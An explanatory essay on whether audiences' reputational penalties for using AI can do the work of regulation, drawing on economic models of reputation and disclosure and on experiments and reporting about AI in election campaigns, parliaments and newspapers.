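# Reputational penalties for using AI, and whether they can do the work of regulation

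## How a loss of reputation could govern AI use

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write text that can pass for a person's work, and similar systems produce images, audio and video. Politicians, newspapers, novelists and companies use them, and some of their audiences object. A voter may trust a candidate less after learning that an AI system made the campaign's video, and a subscriber may cancel after learning that a chatbot wrote the column. Such reactions penalize the user of AI even where no law forbids the use and no inspector looks for it. Whether that penalty can restrain AI use without a regulator depends largely on incentives. Economists studied a similar problem, what keeps sellers honest, long before generative AI existed.

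Suppose a private tutor, who writes to every family each term about their child's progress, has a chatbot write the letters one term. Disclosure means telling the parents, by choice or because a rule requires it. Concealment means saying nothing, although the parents would want to know. Exposure means the audience learns of the AI use from someone other than the user, as when two mothers compare letters and find the same three paragraphs in both. In other cases the source might be a journalist, a platform, or a person running a detector (software that estimates whether AI produced a text or image). If some families then leave the tutor and others stop believing her letters, she has suffered a reputational penalty, which is any loss of trust, sales, votes or other support that someone suffers because an audience learns they used AI. Disclosure can also bring on this penalty.

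Now suppose the tutor goes back to writing her own letters, because she would lose more if families left than she gains from the free evenings. The rule she follows is self-enforcing, meaning that people keep it because they would lose more than they gain by breaking it, without any authority imposing a sanction. Telser (1980) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*. Each party stays in an agreement until the gain from quitting now exceeds the expected present value of continuing, which is what the expected future gains are worth today.

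### The threat of losing repeat customers

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of a lost reputation keeps a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money. A seller promises a good product at a high price, and buyers cannot check the quality until they own it. The seller can deliver a cheaper product and keep the difference, but only once, because every buyer then hears of it and nobody again pays that seller for quality they cannot check beforehand.

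Klein and Leffler showed that even such perfect gossip is not enough to keep sellers honest. Under textbook competition the price falls to the cost of production, so an honest seller earns nothing above its costs and has nothing to lose when customers leave. Sellers therefore cheat, and buyers, foreseeing this, refuse to pay for anything better than the minimum quality. Sellers stay honest only if the price is some way above the costs they could recover by closing down. Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good conduct.

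In the simplest case the premium brings in π dollars a year forever. At an interest rate of r, that stream is worth π/r today, and the seller stays honest if

π/r > G,

where G is the one-time gain from cheating. At 5 percent interest, a premium of $100 a year is worth $2,000. It outweighs a temptation of $1,500 and fails against one of $2,500.

Competitors who want a share of the premium spend money on advertising, signs and a name that customers recognize. Much of that spending is worthless to a firm that loses its customers' trust, so it works like collateral. By this reasoning, an old newspaper risks far more by hiding AI use than an anonymous e-book seller, who can reopen next week under another name. Klein and Leffler's model, however, rules out reopening under a new name in the same industry.

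It also assumes that buyers know which firm made the product. Otherwise, one firm's cheating would damage every firm in the trade, and the cheat would bear only part of the loss. It assumes that buyers talk to one another and remember. If new customers who have heard nothing keep arriving, the premium has to be larger. Finally, it assumes that nobody knows when the seller's last sale will come. If everyone knew, the seller would cheat in the final round because no later sales would be at stake. Buyers would expect that and pay only for minimum quality, so the seller would have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, back to the first.

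The assumption that causes the most trouble for AI is that buyers discover quality after the purchase. A customer learns how a hamburger tastes by eating it, but a reader can finish a novel, enjoy it, and never find out whether a person wrote it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes credence goods, whose quality buyers have difficulty judging by inspection or experience. Human authorship is a credence quality for an audience that cares how a work came about. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to warn that in large, anonymous markets, reputation alone may also be too noisy, or too easy to manipulate, to separate good sellers from bad.

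### What an audience can infer from silence

Exposure might be unnecessary if audiences drew the right conclusion from a seller's silence. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) showed how they could, even with a single seller whom the buyer will never meet again. The seller in his model can be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any claim after the sale at no cost.

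Grossman's example is a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. If the label reads "at least six," the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold data about his product but may not misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism," so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

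Economists call this process unraveling, because sellers stop concealing one after another, starting with those who have the least to hide. Take five illustrators who use AI for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of their work, and clients who pay less the more AI there is. If all five keep quiet, clients assume that each uses AI for the average share, 50 percent. The illustrator who uses none therefore gains by announcing it. The average among the four who remain silent is now 62.5 percent, so the one at 25 percent gains by disclosing too, and the average rises to 75. The illustrator at 50 percent discloses next, then the one at 75. Only the illustrator who uses AI for everything is still silent, and clients can infer why. If real markets worked like this, a law requiring AI labels would add expense but no information, as Dranove and Jin conclude from the theory for product quality in general.

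All of this depends on clients being able to check what illustrators claim. Grossman contrasted a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check by counting, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world." Milgrom acknowledged that his basic model goes further and assumes the buyer can verify even a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, which amounts to detecting concealment. The claim "I drew this without AI" is clear, but a client cannot confirm it by looking at the drawing, and detectors make mistakes. If a false claim carries no risk, an illustrator who uses AI for everything will also claim to use none, and clients will learn nothing from the claim.

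Honest makers may also be unable to prove what they did. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test of a product occasionally gives no clear result. A seller with a good result announces it, while one with a bad result keeps quiet and passes for a seller whose test was inconclusive, so the buyer can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst result. An illustrator who works by hand but kept no sketches is in much the same position as the seller with the inconclusive test, and illustrators who use AI can pass for someone like that by offering no proof.

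Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result and call several of them strong. Disclosure has to cost nothing. Sellers have to know the quality of what they sell, which is doubtful for a magazine that buys pictures from an agency. Buyers have to want the same thing, whereas some readers may not care about AI and a few may prefer it. Buyers also have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion, but people who never wonder whether AI wrote a text will infer nothing from a missing label. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants did not usually publish their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them. Laws that compel disclosure of AI use respond to the same kind of failure.

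### Five conditions for a penalty to govern

Put in terms of AI, the economics comes down to five conditions that a reputational penalty must meet before it can govern anyone's conduct:

1. The audience learns of the AI use, by disclosure or by exposure.
2. The audience thinks less of the user as a result.
3. The audience acts on that opinion, for instance by not buying, not subscribing or not voting.
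4. The user expects to lose more from this than AI saves or earns.
5. The penalty falls harder on harmful use and concealment than on harmless use and honesty.

A penalty that met only the first four would still deter people, but possibly from the wrong things. A campaign that fabricates a recording of its opponent and one that has a chatbot tidy a press release have both used AI. If voters punish the two alike, they discourage the tidying as much as the forgery. And if they punish a campaign that admits using AI as severely as one that hides it, they give campaigns a reason to hide it.

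Suppose AI saves a company $1,000 on a brochure, and exposure would cost it $3,000 in lost business. Concealed use then costs the company, on average, $3,000 times the chance of exposure, so the threat of exposure deters only if that chance is above one third. If the chance is lower, the company gains on average by using AI and concealing it, even though exposure would cost three times what AI saved.

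Suppose the company could also admit the AI use, but would lose $1,000 in business by doing so. It would then be no better off than if it had paid a designer. If it conceals the AI use and has a one-in-five chance of exposure, it loses $600 on average and is still $400 better off, so it does better by concealing than by admitting.

| Chance of exposure | Average cost of concealment | Net gain from AI, concealed | Net gain from AI, admitted |
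|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $600 | $400 | $0 |
| 1 in 3 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 in 2 | $1,500 | –$500 | $0 |

Any of three changes would reverse the result at the top of the table. The chance of exposure could rise above one third, or the cost of exposure could rise above $5,000, since a fifth of that is $1,000. Audiences could also penalize companies less for admitting they use AI. If admission cost only $300, the company would keep $700 by being honest and $400 by hiding its AI use. With this last change, unlike the other two, the company would keep using AI but stop hiding it. Audiences should therefore behave differently depending on whether they want less AI or honesty about it, though the same people may want both.

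The $3,000 also varies between sellers. In Klein and Leffler's account, it is the value of future business, which is large for an established firm and close to nothing for someone making a single sale. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) gives a full formal model of the choice between admitting AI use and hiding it, with imperfect detection and creators who differ from one another.

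### How label experiments work

Most of the evidence on whether audiences think less of AI users comes from experiments with labels, usually survey experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a questionnaire, so they can read a difference in the answers as an effect of the version, plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. In a label experiment, everyone sees the same story or picture, but researchers tell some respondents that AI made it and others that a person did. The disclosure penalty is the drop in evaluation under the AI label.

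Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If a story scores 5.0 with a human byline and 4.7 with an AI label, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2, which is small by convention. Many of the studies are preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data, so that they could not search afterwards for a comparison that happened to show an effect.

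The studies differ in design, which affects what the gap means. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labeled as AI-generated and half of whom saw it without a label. That comparison is close to what a labeling rule would change, but the unlabeled group may have had suspicions about who wrote the text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) had each participant rate a fictitious author twice. Between ratings, participants were told what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, and saw those sentences highlighted. This design shows how an individual's opinion changes, but it also makes the study's purpose fairly obvious. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) lists experimenter demand effects,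 where participants answer as they think the researcher wishes, among the problems such designs must address.

An experiment that adds an AI label to a text reveals little about why people react to it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that telling respondents one fact changes their beliefs about others. For example, people who read that a country is a democracy become more likely to picture it in Europe. Similarly, readers who see an AI label may suppose that the writer took less trouble or checked fewer facts. The difference in ratings between labelled and unlabelled texts therefore combines these guesses with AI aversion, the preference for a human source when the output is the same or equally good. Separating the two hardly matters for predicting what a label does today, since a real label would prompt the same guesses, but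 it matters a good deal for predicting whether the penalty will last. A penalty based on expected errors should shrink as people come to expect fewer of them.

Holding the content constant also limits what an experiment can show. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), Manav Raj of the Wharton School says that his own experiments, which use this design, do not address the quality of AI-generated work at all. Outside the laboratory, work made with AI may be better or worse than what it replaces, and audiences respond to that as well as to the label.

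A respondent can also mark a story down by half a point without giving up or canceling anything. Abel and Johnson, who ran an experiment with a short story by OpenAI's GPT-4, were concerned from the start that people who say they prefer human work may not act on that preference as consumers. Studies that record payments, purchases or votes come closer to measuring the losses that would deter a user of AI. In every label experiment, the researcher supplies the information about AI, so the results cannot show how often an audience would have found out on its own.

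## Election campaigns that use AI

Politicians need public approval to keep their jobs, so reputational penalties should be more likely to restrain them than most people. American voters dislike the use of AI in campaigns, especially when it is used to deceive. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether voters then think less of the politicians responsible, and their experiments measured opinions, not votes. Meanwhile, campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in 2026 than in any earlier election.

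### What voters object to

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran three preregistered studies of the American public between April and June 2024 and reported them in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026). They sorted campaigns' uses of AI into three types. Operations means internal work, such as transcribing recordings or deciding where to send staff and money. Outreach means finding persuadable voters and fitting messages to them. Deception includes deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of a real person) and astroturfing, in which a campaign uses software to pose as a crowd of ordinary citizens.

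The opening study was a survey of 1,199 people, with quotas to match the electorate. Each person read descriptions of nine of the fifteen uses of AI, three of each type, and rated on seven-point scales how much each use worried them and whether it broke the norms of campaigning. The table gives the share who answered above the midpoint for some of the fifteen uses.

| Use of AI | Type | Worried | Saw a norm violation |
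|---|---|---|---|
| Astroturfing on social media | Deception | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | Deception | 72% | 68% |
| Deceptive robocalls | Deception | 69% | 64% |
| Optimizing ads | Outreach | 64% | 58% |
| Data-driven targeting | Outreach | 56% | 56% |
| Automating interactions | Operations | 68% | 64% |
| Writing | Operations | 63% | 55% |
| Transcription | Operations | 54% | 53% |
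| Allocating resources | Operations | 50% | 48% |

Respondents objected to deception only slightly more than to other uses of AI. On average across five uses in each category, 67 percent saw a norm violation in deception, compared with 57 percent in outreach and 55 percent in operations. More than half thought a campaign violates a norm by using AI for transcription, and automated conversations with supporters and volunteers bothered people about as much as deceptive robocalls did. A reputational penalty based on these opinions would be only slightly harsher for harmful uses than for harmless ones.

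News coverage may be part of the reason. Jungherr and colleagues also examined 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections and found that 64 percent discussed deception, while 9 percent discussed operations or outreach. People who have read only about deepfakes may well think of them whenever they hear that a campaign uses AI.

Opinion had not softened by the autumn of 2026. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a poll of likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade group. Ninety-five percent said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Eighty-four percent also rejected using an AI voice to imitate the campaign's own candidate, even though the candidate could have approved every word.

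### Disapproval that leaves the party unharmed

Jungherr and colleagues then tested whether this disapproval affects how people see parties and elections. They divided 1,985 respondents into four groups of almost 500. Three groups each read about campaigns using AI for one purpose (deception, outreach or operations), and the fourth read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried than the other groups and more likely to think a norm had been broken. But they did not rate the political parties lower or think elections less fair.

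Since that experiment did not single out one party's misconduct, the researchers ran a larger one with 4,451 people: 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Within each group, some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some read about deceptive use by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Both Democrats and Republicans recognized deceptive use by their own side as a norm violation. But neither party's favorability fell among its supporters, its opponents or independents.

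A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that nothing changed, or that the study was too noisy to detect a change. Researchers can tell the two apart with an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest change that would matter and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose they choose 3 points on a 100-point favorability scale. If the plausible range for the true effect runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1, they can conclude that favorability stayed about the same. If it runs from a loss of 8 to a gain of 6, they have learned very little. Jungherr and colleagues ran equivalence tests on their results and found no substantial shift in any group.

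The researchers attribute this to partisan loyalty. People tend to discount or excuse bad news about a party they support, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, so a party can break a norm without losing its own voters. This fits the supporters' reactions well but does not explain those of independents, who had no party to protect and whom the researchers had expected to react more strongly. Opponents should have reacted more strongly too, although many may have already rated the other party so low that one more offense made no difference.

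A simpler explanation for all three groups may be that respondents rated the party, while the texts described what candidates had done. A voter might reject a candidate who faked a recording without changing her view of the Republican or Democratic Party, because she formed that view over many years and from much else. The experiment shows that a party's standing can survive its candidates' deceptive use of AI, but it does not show what happens to the candidate.

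The disapproval did affect opinions of AI itself. In the four-group experiment, 38 percent of people who had read about deception supported a complete stop to the development and use of AI, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing. In the larger experiment, Democrats became more favorable to a halt whichever party had used AI deceptively. Unlike Klein and Leffler's buyers who cannot identify the cheat, these respondents knew which party was responsible, yet they turned against the technology as a whole, including people who develop it or use it for harmless purposes. Jungherr and colleagues do not expect such opinions to become law automatically. They point to gun control, where legislators have not acted for years despite strong public concern.

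They also concede that a short written description is a weak substitute for a real scandal. Respondents read about deception once, whereas a voter in a contested state might see the fake video several times, then see the news coverage, then hear friends argue about it.

### Experiments that find a cost

Other researchers have found that AI does lower people's opinions of political messages and of those who send them. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes how the consultants' foundation tested a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promotes himself and criticizes his opponent. The foundation made one version without AI and another, from the same script, in which AI produced the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial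 intelligence," and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

Approval of the message fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. Viewers then paid closer attention and became more skeptical. Larger lettering reduced trust, while many viewers never noticed the small version. People more familiar with technology were less likely to lose trust.

The notice hurt both versions, so the penalty cannot have come from anything odd in the AI footage. A campaign that labeled an honest ad by mistake, or out of caution, would face it too. However, the magazine did not report the size of the drop, and the association represents the people who make these ads. Its advocacy director used the findings to criticize state disclaimer rules. Still, researchers at New York University had reported in 2024 that disclaimers of this kind lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who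 ran the ad.

The most precise estimates come from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports the same preregistered experiment on 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, run in February and March 2026. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. For half the participants the conversation would be with a human campaigner, and for half with an AI chatbot. The researchers also varied whether the campaign aimed to inform people or to change their minds.

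People judged the chatbot more harshly on five of six measures in both countries. They found the outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to hold their own opinions, and said they would be more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future. They also thought worse of the organization behind it. On a seven-point scale of negative views of the organization, using a chatbot added 0.55 points in the US and 0.48 in Britain (Cohen's d of around 0.4 in each case), more than openly trying to change people's minds, which added 0.38 and 0.40.

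The sixth measure was willingness to take part in the conversation. On a seven-point scale, the difference between chatbot and human was 0.02 points in the US and 0.03 in Britain, far too small to distinguish from zero. Participants resented the chatbot and the people who had sent it, but were no less willing to talk to it. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were comparatively more open to a chatbot than others were, perhaps because talking to a machine is less awkward.

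### A label does not cancel the message

A campaign might accept some loss of trust if its message still persuaded voters. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing prescription drugs. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

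The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that gain by 0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from –1.7 to 2.0. Even at the low end of that range, a labeled message would keep more than four fifths of its effect. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, although nearly 95 percent of those who saw the label believed it. Older participants were an exception, moving about 3 points less when told the author was an AI than when told it was a human.

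Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people hold firm views, because a label was most likely to make a difference there. They also used messages based on evidence and expert endorsement, and they suggest that an AI label might do more harm to a more personal appeal. A reader can weigh an argument for drug imports without trusting whoever wrote it, but has to trust a candidate to believe the candidate's promise to be honest in office.

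### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whom the respondents were judging and what they already knew. The candidate for mayor was fictional, so viewers knew only what was in the ad, and a notice about AI was a large part of that. The organization in the chatbot experiment had no name or record, and it held a view that the participant opposed. Americans, by contrast, have watched the Republican and Democratic parties for decades, so a single new fact should change their opinion of a party less than their opinion of a stranger.

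The measures also differ. Viewers of the mock ad recorded their reactions as the notice appeared. Those reactions might fade before the ad ends, and an election can be weeks away.

A lower rating also does not necessarily change a vote. Suppose a voter rates her party's candidate 70 out of 100 and the opponent 30. If an AI-generated video lowers her candidate's rating by 10 points, he still leads by 30, and she votes for him. In a primary, where she might rate two candidates from her own party 70 and 65, a 10-point drop for the first would change her vote. A reader who dislikes an AI-written column can switch newspapers or cancel altogether, but a partisan voter in a general election usually has only one realistic alternative, which she often likes much less.

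If this reasoning is right, using AI should hurt little-known candidates the most, particularly in primaries and local races where party labels give voters less guidance. It should hurt major-party nominees in general elections the least.

### What campaigns did in 2026

Fear of a bad reaction seems to have made campaigns more cautious about AI for a time. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to respond badly. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, warned that the restraint of 2024 might not last into the next election. Even in the 2024 race, three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. The chatbots used OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI suspended two of them. One of the two, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, came back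 after his campaign changed suppliers.

In 2024, campaigns held back from using AI because they feared a reputational penalty, but Jungherr and colleagues could not detect one in party ratings that summer. By 2026, many campaigns had stopped holding back. Advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that year's midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter (reported in Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran 90 percent of the ads.

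By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent of them carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The project's September count, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), explains that the group finds these ads by following news reports, having staff look for AI visuals, and searching for AI disclaimers. Because this makes labeled ads the easiest to find, the true share of AI ads with a label is probably even lower. In the September count, unlabeled ads made up 69 percent of the total but 78 percent of the spending, so campaigns spent more on average per unlabeled ad than per labeled one.

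Campaigns also use AI in many ways that voters never see. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. They use the tools for tasks such as drafting scripts, analyzing data and writing fundraising emails.

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans run more AI ads because their voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favorably, given their leaders' support for the AI industry. That may be true of the ads, but evidence from 2024 suggests that Republicans were warier than Democrats of AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues found that, among people who had read nothing about deception, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats wanted AI development halted. Those samples were not representative, and Republican opinion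 may have changed since. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that distrust of AI is the one thing left and right seem to agree on.

### Whether any candidate paid for it

The best-known case is the US Senate race in Texas between the Republican Ken Paxton and the Democrat James Talarico. One of Paxton's ads showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a monologue about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. Talarico replied that his opponents were lying about a candidate. PolitiFact found that in other clips the AI-generated Talarico read out posts the real one had written. Kreps thought that Paxton was running an unnecessary risk and would have done better to just quote Talarico.

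Talarico won, but his win doesn't show that Texans punished Paxton for the fakes. Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost heavily that November in races of every kind, so any habit more common among Republican candidates would have been correlated with losing in 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, one would have to compare Republicans who ran AI ads with similar Republicans, in similar places, who did not. After the election, Javaid (2026) wrote in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not swayed voters. If so, they neither helped much nor caused a great backlash. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try, which they probably would not have said if they blamed AI for their defeat.

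A reputational penalty seems more plausible in smaller races, where some heavy users of AI did lose. Jonathan Lockwood posted many AI videos during his Republican primary campaign for a congressional seat in Oregon and lost in May, the state's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), reported. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed men released AI clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The men lost, according to a reporter interviewed in The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. During a Republican primary runoff in Alabama, Secretary of State Wes Allen ran an ad in which an AI raccoon claimed to be his opponent's pet and to sleep in his bed. Many people called the ad weird or "creepy," the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reported.

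These cases fit the idea that little-known candidates have more to lose, but they are weak evidence for it. Journalists write about the strangest ads, and candidates who expect to lose anyway may be more willing to try them. Lockwood had a reputation for provocation before he made his videos. The only formal consequence he faced was an investigation by the state into whether he had broken its law on disclosing AI in political ads.

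Some campaigns may be aiming their AI videos at people other than local voters. The election site FiftyPlusOne speculates, based on the Pratt campaign for mayor, that the main audience for such videos is online influencers who already support the candidate. If they share a video widely, the candidate can gain followers, a national profile and donations from other states, even if voters in the city dislike the video and it wins no votes there.

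An attack can also work on people who know it is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that an ad's emotional effect can persist even when viewers recognize the ad as synthetic. Gallegos and colleagues similarly found that written arguments persuaded people just as well when labeled as AI-generated. A campaign that fakes a video of its opponent may therefore lose a little trust when exposed but keep most of what it gained from the video.

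### Undisclosed AI text in parliaments

Viewers could recognize the crayon and the raccoon as artificial, but text gives readers much less evidence of AI use. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI writing in 4,209 written statements from the British Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one, published between 2021 and April 2026. They trained a detector for each language on older texts, which people had certainly written, and on versions of those texts that AI models had produced from summaries. The detector gives every word and pair of words a weight, positive if AI uses it more and negative if people do, and adds up the weights. Anyone can check which words led to a result, which matters when the result could damage someone's reputation.

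They ran the detector on whole texts, and then on single paragraphs to catch documents written only partly by AI.

| | Whole text flagged, first period | Whole text flagged, latest period | Any paragraph flagged, first period | Any paragraph flagged, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (2021 and 2026) | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden (2021–22 and 2025–26) | 0.03% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

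The earliest texts predate ChatGPT, so anything the detector flags in them is a false alarm. Subtracting the rate of false alarms leaves roughly 13 percent of British statements in early 2026, and 8 percent of recent Swedish motions, with at least one paragraph that AI probably wrote. This assumes that the detector errs as often now as it did in 2021. If people have since picked up phrases from the chatbots they use, the detector will now flag more human writing. But it may also miss AI text that someone has revised thoroughly.

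Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for the names of popular chatbots and related words, read every match, and found that no author disclosed using AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of parliaments, advises members to label documents written with AI help, but its guidelines are not binding. Readers are unlikely to notice undisclosed AI use, since people generally do about as well as chance at telling AI text from human text.

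British voters might well mind politicians using AI if they knew about it. Suvanto and colleagues cite Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), who found that nearly half of UK respondents did not support members of parliament using AI assistants. A member who labeled a statement as AI-assisted would risk disapproval that they could probably avoid by saying nothing.

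## Newsrooms that use AI

Like members of parliament, news publishers can avoid disapproval by not mentioning that they use AI. Exposure should harm publishers more, because newspapers depend on their readers' trust, but most American papers that print AI-generated text do not disclose it.

### What newspapers leave out

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, meaning that some passages look human and others look like AI. Pangram labeled 5.2 percent AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, so it found some AI text in about one article in eleven.

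Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, which is a reason to check the detector's record. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 articles it flagged in 2025 would be false alarms. Results from a rival detector, GPTZero, matched Pangram's for 78 percent of a sample of flagged articles, and the researchers think most of the mismatches were over mixed texts. The share of articles with some AI text is therefore more certain than the amount of AI text in each.

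Small papers used AI far more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger papers. Among owners, the rate ranged from under 1 percent at Hearst to over 15 percent at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media. Klein and Leffler's model would predict this pattern, since a famous paper has more future business to lose. But large papers also employ more reporters and editors, and might use less AI for that reason alone.

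In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal for AI use, compared with 0.7 percent of the same papers' news articles. Regular columnists hardly used AI. The flagged opinion pieces came mostly from guests, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. A columnist risks more than a senator by using AI, because only the columnist's income depends on what readers think of their writing. Russell and colleagues offer a plainer explanation, that guests lack the editors and routines that staff writers have.

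The researchers read 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI and 12 allowed it under stated conditions. The other two banned AI-written content, yet each had published one of the flagged articles. Some of the failures to disclose may be harmless, because a mixed label doesn't distinguish between a reporter who used AI to tidy sentences and one who used it to write half the story. Others are harder to excuse, such as the AI-written replies the researchers found in *Dear Annie*, a widely published advice column whose readers write in about their personal troubles.

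AI-written articles also contained more mistakes. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written for hallucinations (fluent but false claims, such as invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates). They found at least one in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Readers in 2025 therefore had good reason to trust AI-written news less, if they could identify it. AI models have improved since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

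### A news photo and its AI double

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a news outlet illustrates a story with AI. In the preregistered experiment, 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a site whose contributors are academics. Half saw the original news agency photo, with or without a credit. The other half saw a nearly indistinguishable AI image of the same scene, with or without a label stating that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had created it.

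Readers then decided whether to sign up for the outlet's weekly newsletter. Signing up was free, but it was still a choice about what to read. The researchers waited until after this decision to ask whether the picture was AI-generated and how accurate, trustworthy and good the outlet seemed.

| Picture | Readers who said it was AI | Readers who wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
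| Photo, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label had an average effect on demand that the researchers could distinguish from chance. But they could rule out only changes larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. A fall of 5 points from 37 percent would mean losing more than one sign-up in eight, so the experiment could have missed a loss that a publisher would notice. Average ratings of the outlet also barely changed, except that readers rated it lower with the labeled AI image than with the credited photo.

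The averages hide a large difference between readers who believed they had seen an AI image and those who believed they had seen a photo. In every comparison, those who believed the image was AI signed up less often. Among readers who judged the picture's origin correctly, those shown the AI image signed up 9 to 10 points less often than those shown the photo. Among readers who judged it wrongly, those shown the AI image signed up 8 to 10 points more often, but they thought it was a photo, while those shown the photo thought it was AI.

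Adena and colleagues found that among readers who held the same belief about whether a picture was AI-generated, it made no difference which picture they had actually seen. Readers who suspected AI also rated the outlet lower, by roughly half to three quarters of a standard deviation. The researchers' explanation is that a reader who thinks a site uses AI images may conclude that it is cutting costs or that its editors check less. Someone who mistakes an AI image for a photo has no reason to conclude this, and a photographer's honesty doesn't help if readers mistake her work for AI.

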